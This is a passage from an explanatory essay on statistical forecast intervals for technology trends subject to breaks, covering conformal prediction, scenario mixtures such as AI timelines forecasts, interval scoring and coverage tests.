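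For technologies, the obvious substitute for one long series is many short ones. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts give a rough upper limit on the break rate. At 20 years ahead, with windows of five changes, the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. If breaks alone caused the excess, λω² would be about 0.03K² a year, equivalent to one break as large as the volatility every 33 years. Using this value instead of the 0.1K² in the example above would reduce the standard deviation at ten years from 1.32 to 0.89, and the 95% interval from a factor of 13 either way to a factor of 5.8.

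Even the lower value could be too high, because it probably includes some real correlation between shocks, or too low, because Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that kept improving. The estimate is also based on the few technologies with enough data for 20-year forecasts.

Rare, very large breaks make any pooled rate unstable because the formula squares their size. The 2008 break in sequencing costs was about seven times the volatility, so it counts as much as 49 breaks equal to the volatility. If the 53 technologies averaged 20 years of data, this one break would add nearly 0.05K² a year to a rate calculated by counting breaks. That is more than the limit from the hindcasts, in which the short sequencing series supplied very few forecasts.

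Surveys of past discontinuities in technology could provide more cases, but a forecaster would have to check whether each one was a change in drift. Many famous discontinuities are jumps in level, after which progress may return to its former rate. Random jumps with variance J² add only λJ²τ to the forecast variance, which grows no faster than the variance from ordinary shocks. To be useful for estimating breaks in drift, a survey must record the growth rate for several years on both sides of each event.

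A survey that starts from well-known breakthroughs will overestimate the rate of breaks, λ, because it leaves out the technologies in which nothing unusual happened. To estimate λ, researchers would need to choose the technologies before looking at their histories, then divide the number of breaks by the total number of years observed across all of them.

### Mixtures of named scenarios

Random breaks with mean zero widen the interval equally in both directions. Forecasters often have reason to expect a change in one direction, and they can express this by assigning a probability to each of several possible paths.

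In the worked example from the first section, with a drift of 0.3 and a known volatility of 0.2, the 95% interval for growth over five years runs from 1.9-fold to 11-fold. Suppose there is also a chance that growth stops as soon as the forecast is made. The mixture gives these intervals:

| Probability that growth stops | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 2% | 1.5-fold | 11-fold |
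| 10% | 0.74-fold | 11-fold |
| 30% | 0.54-fold | 10-fold |

Including a downward scenario lowers the interval's lower limit much more than its upper one. Raising the scenario's probability from 2% to 10% halves the lower limit, but raising it from 10% to 30% changes the limit much less. A 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of outcomes, so a downward scenario with a 2% probability can fall mostly outside it, but one with a 10% probability cannot. Forecasters can seldom tell a 2% probability from a 10% one.

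The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a mixture like this to forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the coding tasks of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from a task time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and allowed three paths. The table shows Lifland's weights and what each path implies by itself, before the model's other adjustments. Jurkovic gave the exponential path a weight of 50% and the faster one 40%.

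| Path | Weight | Each doubling takes | Growth after three years | Time to reach a ten-year task time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | 45% | 10% less time than the last | 40,000-fold | 3.1 years |
| Exponential | 45% | the same time | 256-fold | 6.1 years |
| Slower than exponential | 10% | 10% more time than the last | 72-fold | 14 years |

The distribution of the task time horizon after three years is strongly skewed towards high values, and that of the date when the horizon reaches ten years is skewed towards late dates. On the faster path, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all the doublings together take 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure that this could happen under METR's definition, which requires a fixed success rate on tasks of every length.

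AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains why the group gave the faster path so much weight. People finish long projects by dividing them into shorter ones, so an AI that had learned to plan and organise might need few new skills to go from one-year tasks to much longer ones. Measured growth had also sped up in 2024, and AI systems might begin to accelerate AI research. As a counterargument, the group mentions that the easiest improvements usually come first.

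Forecasters could not quickly determine the weights from the data, because after one year the faster path is only about 20% above the exponential one, well within METR's measurement error for a single model. After three years the difference is more than 150-fold.

With Lifland's parameters, the full simulation gave a median date of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. The interval extended less than two years before the median and more than 11 years after it. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, and the median moved to February 2029, with an interval from April 2026 to 2052. A new treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months to the median, and changing the point at which faster growth could begin added another five. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing all the problems that two critics had raised moved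 the median to November 2029. The group replaced the model at the end of 2025.

The final median was inside the original interval, so the interval was wide enough to allow for the modelling mistakes. But the revisions also show how much such a forecast depends on choices that cannot be checked against past data. Lifland and Jurkovic say that theirs relies substantially on intuitive judgement. A mixture also covers only the changes that the forecaster thought of. For example, Epoch AI's 2022 projection allowed for slower growth in training compute but not for faster growth.

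### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from the absolute errors of past forecasts, without using a break process or a list of scenarios. The interval is made just wide enough to have covered the required share of those errors. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals under Multiple Distribution Shifts*, gives the standard rule. With m past errors and an allowed miss rate of α, the half-width is the kth smallest error, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

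The resulting interval has at least its stated coverage on average, whatever the distribution of the errors and however poor the forecasting model. This requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a break violates that condition.

In *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, Li (2026) tested a forecast interval on a break whose date was known in advance. On 1 October 2021, Australia's electricity market began settling trades every five minutes. Li forecast daily prices in New South Wales and fixed the width of a 90% interval using errors from before the change. The interval covered the price on only 206 of the next 400 days, or 51.5%.

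This was the worst of nine announced changes in electricity markets and US monetary policy. Similar fixed intervals covered 66% of days after an interest-rate decision in March 2022 and 77% after a market reform in Texas. Coverage was between 88% and 90% after four of the other changes, and 98% and 99% after the remaining two. An announced rule change does not always change the forecast errors. The Australian period also includes the energy crisis of June 2022, when the operator suspended the spot market, so the new settlement rule was probably not the only cause of the misses.

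Li compared two ways of restarting at the announced date. One calculates the interval's width from new errors only. The other restarts adaptive conformal inference, a method that widens the interval after every miss and narrows it after every success. For a 90% interval, one miss widens it nine times as much as one success narrows it, so the width settles only when about one outcome in ten is a miss.

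In New South Wales, neither restart fixed the problem. On the 50th day after the change, every method's interval was so narrow that it would have covered at most 45% of the remaining days. Li also measured how far each interval's coverage was from 90%. Averaged over most of the period, the distance was 42 percentage points for the adaptive method with a restart, 43 without one, and 49 for the method that discarded old errors.

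Yet the best adaptive method missed on close to 10% of the 400 days. Intervals that are too narrow in one part of a period and too wide in another can still produce the right overall miss rate. That record would be good enough for auditing the past year, but not for relying on the next interval.

Restarting worked better in simulations, where the errors kept one distribution after the break. At the 50th forecast after a large shift, intervals built only from post-break errors had coverage within 3.5 percentage points of 90% on average. The best method that was not given the break date came within 5.2 points. When no break had occurred, discarding the old errors increased the average gap between actual coverage and 90% from 1.7 points to 3.6.

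Annual technology forecasts add at most one error a year, which is too slow for resetting an interval after a break. Under the standard rule for building intervals from past errors, a 90% interval needs at least nine errors and a 95% interval needs 19. For forecasts five years ahead, collecting 19 errors from periods that do not overlap would take 95 years. Even with nine independent errors, the width is unreliable, and one such 90% interval in ten has a true coverage below 77%. An adaptive method is no quicker, because the forecaster must wait ten years to learn whether a ten-year forecast missed.

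Conformal methods can stay reliable through large economic changes when data are plentiful. Oancea tested several on 48 economic and financial series. The study's new method gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions and adjusts after misses. It stayed closest to its stated coverage overall, including during the inflation surge of 2021–23, and covered at least 80% of outcomes on every series. A competing method had narrower intervals but fell below its stated coverage on 20 of the 48 series.

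Technology forecasters can get enough forecast errors to estimate an interval's width only by including errors from other technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did. An interval based on these pooled errors partly allows for future breaks, but only if the new technology resembles the others.

### Weighing misses against width

Each of these methods can reach any coverage if the forecaster makes the interval wide enough, so comparing them requires a measure that also penalises width. The interval score, which Oancea uses, is

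score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of width. Extending both ends by a small amount x adds 2x to every score and subtracts 40x from the score of each miss. This lowers the average score only if more than one outcome in 20 falls outside. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the interval they believe in, and statisticians call a score with this property proper.

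The score can show whether allowing for breaks is worth the extra width. The table gives expected scores on the log scale for a forecast ten years ahead, using the earlier break process with λ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2.

| 95% interval | If no breaks can occur | If breaks follow the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores breaks (factor of 3.5 either way) | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| Allows for breaks (factor of 13 either way) | 5.2 | 7.7 |

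The wider interval has the better expected score if the forecaster gives the break process more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. A forecaster who thinks breaks are much less likely can expect a better score from the narrower interval, even though it will occasionally miss badly.

Oancea warns that an average score can hide poor coverage on some series, and recommends reporting coverage alongside the average. One extreme miss can also decide a comparison. The 2007 forecast of sequencing costs for October 2011 would have scored about 158, of which the interval's width contributed 2.4. In a test of 50 technologies, that forecast would add about three points to the average score, as much as the expected score of a ten-year forecast for a technology without breaks.

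## What does a stated probability mean when the trend may break?

A forecaster can attach "90%" to a narrow interval that ignores breaks or to a much wider one that allows for them, and both labels can be correct, because they refer to different probabilities:

- A conditional probability applies only if the present process continues, with the same drift and volatility.
- A pooled probability is a success rate across many technologies, including those whose trends break.
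- An all-things-considered probability is the forecaster's degree of belief about one technology, given everything known about it and including the chance of a break.

Farmer and Lafond base their 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 on "experience with many other technologies", so it is a pooled probability. It is the right probability for solar modules, all things considered, only if the forecaster knows nothing that makes a break more or less likely for solar modules than for the other technologies.

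### Right on average, wrong after a break

Suppose a group of technologies each have a volatility of 0.2. In one technology out of ten, the drift rises or falls by 0.2 just after the forecast, and in the other nine it stays the same. If p is the share with a break, then

average coverage = p · (coverage with a break) + (1 − p) · (coverage without one)

The table compares three intervals for ten years ahead, for a forecaster who knows the old drift and the volatility.

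| Interval | Factor either way | Coverage without a break | Coverage with a break | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores breaks | 2.8 | 90% | 6% | 82% |
| Set to cover 90% on average | 4.3 | 98% | 19% | 90% |
| Set to cover 90% after a break | 17 | over 99.99% | 90% | 99% |

A forecaster could call any of these a 90% interval. The middle one has 90% pooled coverage, but it almost never misses while the trend holds and misses about four times in five after a break. Its pooled coverage is also 90% only for a technology with a 10% chance of a break. If the chance is 30%, coverage falls to 74%.

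Statisticians distinguish between marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases, and conditional coverage, which must hold in each kind of case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95% intervals could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

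Intervals with 99% average coverage, as in the table's last row, guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most a tenth of its cases. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give this guarantee with much narrower intervals.

However, a doctor knows a patient's age when making the prediction, whereas a forecaster doesn't know whether a break is coming. All-things-considered intervals can therefore be calibrated even if most of their misses come after breaks. They are miscalibrated if the forecaster had evidence that a break was likely, such as a new manufacturing method about to enter use, but didn't widen them.

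Economists sometimes set a stricter standard for long-run forecasts. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) designed intervals for average growth to keep their coverage under many possible processes, including some in which the mean growth rate drifts. A forecaster who uses such an interval doesn't have to assign a probability to each process, but the interval is wider as a result.

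### How little one trend can show

A method that produces correct 90% intervals should miss about two of 20 independent outcomes. By chance, it would miss none 12% of the time and five or more 4% of the time. A forecaster who treats five or more misses as evidence that the intervals are too narrow would detect a true coverage of 60% about 95% of the time, but a true coverage of 80% only 37% of the time.

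Collecting 20 independent ten-year forecasts from one series would take 200 years. A forecaster who instead makes one every year for 20 years will have all the outcomes after 29 years, but successive forecasts will share nine of their ten years. This overlap makes the number of misses vary so much that, even if the drift is constant and known, the 20 forecasts provide about as much evidence on coverage as four or five independent ones.

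A single break can make most of the 20 forecasts miss. Suppose the drift changes by twice the volatility in the tenth year, and the forecaster always estimates the drift from the latest ten changes. Forecasts made before the break miss because they extend past it, and those made soon after miss because most of the changes in the estimation window predate it. If the forecaster knows the volatility, about 13 of the 20 intervals miss on average. If the forecasts were independent, the probability of 13 or more misses would be about four in a billion, but here the misses are evidence of only one break. If no break occurs in those 29 years, the record contains no evidence about coverage after a break.

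Misses can also cluster because the forecasts share the same past. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a guarantee that holds on average still allows an unusual set of past data to cause misses on nearly all future outcomes. Forecasting several technologies reduces this clustering only if the shocks to each are independent. Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and AI capability all depend on the same few companies, so a fall in investment could break all three trends at once.

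### Testing coverage and independence

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, noted that most earlier studies tested only whether the total number of misses was right, and proposed checking their order too. The coverage test compares the observed miss rate with the stated one. For x misses in n forecasts and an allowed miss rate of α, the statistic is

LR = 2 [x · ln(r/α) + (n − x) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))]

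where r = x/n is the observed miss rate. The statistic is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they move apart. In large samples, a correct method gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

The independence test compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a success. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 intervals at the 90% level, and exactly ten miss, all in a row. The coverage test does not reject the forecasts, because ten is the expected number of misses. The independence statistic is about 47, well above the threshold of 3.84 that both tests use. A joint test adds the two statistics and uses a threshold of 5.99.

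With only 20 forecasts, neither test works well. The coverage test rejects a method with no misses, although a correct 90% method has no misses about one time in eight, so exact binomial probabilities are better. If the only two misses are consecutive, the independence statistic is 2.4, which is too low to reject independence.

Banks have far more data than technology forecasters, and even they have trouble checking stated probabilities. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, examined forecasts of the loss that a bank's portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. He simulated 250 trading days at a time and tested several wrong models at a 5% false alarm rate. The joint test detected a model that assumed constant volatility 56% of the time and one based on the previous 500 returns 33% of the time. It detected two models that estimated volatility from weighted recent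 returns 7% and 12% of the time. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, proposed alternative tests and reported good results in small samples, but any test is limited by the information in the outcomes.

The independence test also requires that the forecast periods do not overlap. Overlapping ten-year forecasts miss in clusters even when every interval is correct, so the test would reject a good method. Forecasters can instead compare the observed pattern of misses with simulated patterns, much as Farmer and Lafond did with the errors of their pooled hindcasts.

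Forecasts of one-off events are even harder to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody has a record of correctly forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because it has not arrived. By AGI they mean mainly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. A good record on precise short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, may not mean accuracy on a vaguer and more distant event.

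### Forecasting a level or a date

A level forecast predicts the value of a quantity at a fixed date, while a date forecast predicts when the quantity will reach a fixed value. Under the drift model, both come from the same calculation.

Let d be the distance to the threshold on the log scale, and µ the drift towards it. The central forecast reaches the threshold after

T = d/µ

periods. By then, accumulated shocks have typically moved the series K√T above or below the forecast. A series that is behind by this amount needs another K√T/µ periods to catch up, so the standard deviation of the arrival date is approximately

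K√T/µ = K√d / µ^(3/2)

If the forecaster estimates the drift from m changes, it becomes K√(T + T²/m)/µ.

Farmer and Lafond calculated the probability that, at each future date, solar modules would be cheaper than a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no price trend. The probability reached 50% after about 11 years, however volatile the competitor's price was. If the competitor's price is fixed, a drift of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 for solar give the crossing date a standard deviation of about five years, ignoring drift uncertainty and correlated shocks. The probability that solar has been cheaper at least once by a given date is higher than the probability that it is cheaper on that date, because solar could take the lead and lose it again.

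The formula gives a single spread for both directions, but late arrivals are more spread out than early ones because the drift is in the denominator. If the threshold is ten years away at a drift of 0.3, a drift of 0.4 brings it forward by 2.5 years and a drift of 0.2 delays it by five. The table uses a drift of 0.3, estimated from ten changes, and a known volatility of 0.2. Each date range starts when the upper limit of the 90% interval for the level reaches the threshold and ends when the lower limit does.

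| Growth needed | Central arrival | 90% range of dates | Delay if the drift is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 5 years | 3 to 10 years | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 10 years | 6 to 18 years | 2 years |
| 400-fold | 20 years | 14 to 33 years | 4 years |

The same small drop in drift delays a distant threshold by more years than a near one because the lost progress accumulates for longer. For slower technologies, the range of dates may have no upper end. For example, with a drift of 0.1 and the same volatility and window, the lower limit of the 90% level interval never rises above its starting point. The range of dates also has no upper end, at any drift, if there is a 10% chance that growth stops permanently before reaching the threshold, because a 90% interval leaves out only 5% of the probability at the late end.

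The same uncertainty can look very different in a forecast of a value at a given date and a forecast of the date a value is reached. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reviews a January forecast of the longest task time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile was about 15 to 40 hours. The best measured value at the time was about five hours, so the median implied a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 15 to 40 hours in only about seven months.

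A few weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, the author judged the forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours for the end of the year. The range was meant to miss two times in five, so even an outcome of 100 hours would be weak evidence of poor calibration.

Level forecasts are also easier to check because their outcomes are due on a known date, whereas a date forecast stays open until the quantity reaches the threshold. If someone checks date forecasts after ten years and counts only thresholds already reached, early arrivals will be overrepresented. The count must also include forecasts that are still open, and those whose latest predicted date has passed are already misses.

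### Breaks that people choose

A government could pass a law to slow a technology's development, or a company could pause its work, as AI developers did with some of their training in 2026. Forecasters disagree about whether a forecast interval should allow for such decisions.

Suppose a quantity has a drift of 0.3 and a volatility of 0.2, both known, and a law would halve the drift from the forecast date. The ten-year 90% interval for the case without the law would cover the outcome only 23% of the time if the law passed. If the law has a 20% chance of passing, overall coverage is

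0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 23% = 77%

So the forecaster could honestly publish the same interval as 90% on condition that there is no such law, or as 77% overall.

The best reason to leave the law out is that the forecast's readers may be deciding whether to pass it. They need to know what would happen with and without it, and an average of the two cases, weighted by a guess about their own decision, is of little use to them. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because the probability of an event doesn't tell decision-makers whether their actions would change it. Technology forecasting already has examples, such as the experience-curve forecast that Lafond and colleagues describe as conditional on a given growth rate of production. Another reason to leave the law out is that past price changes contain little information about whether it will pass.

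An investor or a city planner can't control national policy, so they need the overall probability. Past growth already reflects subsidies, regulations and company decisions, so the historical drift does not describe a world without policy. A forecast that left out every human choice would exclude many of the most likely causes of a break in AI training compute, including lower spending, and would give forecasters an excuse for almost any miss.

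Forecasters can serve both kinds of reader by publishing an interval for each policy and a separate probability that the policy will be adopted. Knowing a policy's start date doesn't remove the uncertainty about its effect. Li proved that when an interval's width is based only on errors since an announced break, the worst-case gap between actual and stated coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of errors. Halving the gap takes four times as many errors, so it shrinks very slowly with annual data.

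Publishing a forecast can also change what people do. If publication raises the chance of the law from 20% to 50%, the interval's overall coverage falls from 77% to 57%. If a government passes the law because of a forecast of dangerously fast progress, that forecast may count as a miss even though it would have been right without the law.

A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. The US semiconductor industry also used the law as a baseline for its technology roadmaps. The steadiness of transistor progress may therefore be partly due to this shared target, which makes it weaker evidence that trends without one will be equally steady. Forecasts of AI progress may also affect the outcome,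 by attracting money and researchers or by prompting regulation.

### What makes an interval checkable

A forecaster needs to state the following before the outcome is known:

- **Series:** the exact quantity, its source, and how to handle later revisions. On the task suite in use when the January forecast was made, METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have told a 24-hour outcome from a 40-hour one.
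- **Date:** the day or period to which a level forecast applies. A date forecast needs a threshold and a rule for whether one crossing is enough or the quantity must stay beyond it.
- **Conditions:** events that would cancel the forecast, described so that others can check them without looking at the outcome. "No law limits training compute before 2030" is a usable condition. "The trend continues" is not, because it would excuse every large miss.
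- **Window:** the past data used to estimate drift and volatility, and whether the width allows for errors in those estimates.
- **Treatment of breaks:** whether the stated probability assumes constant drift or includes possible changes, and the assumed rate and size of those changes.

How forecasters treat breaks can matter more than everything else on this list. In the earlier example, which averaged one break a decade, allowing for future breaks widened the ten-year 95% interval from a factor of 3.5 either way to a factor of 13.
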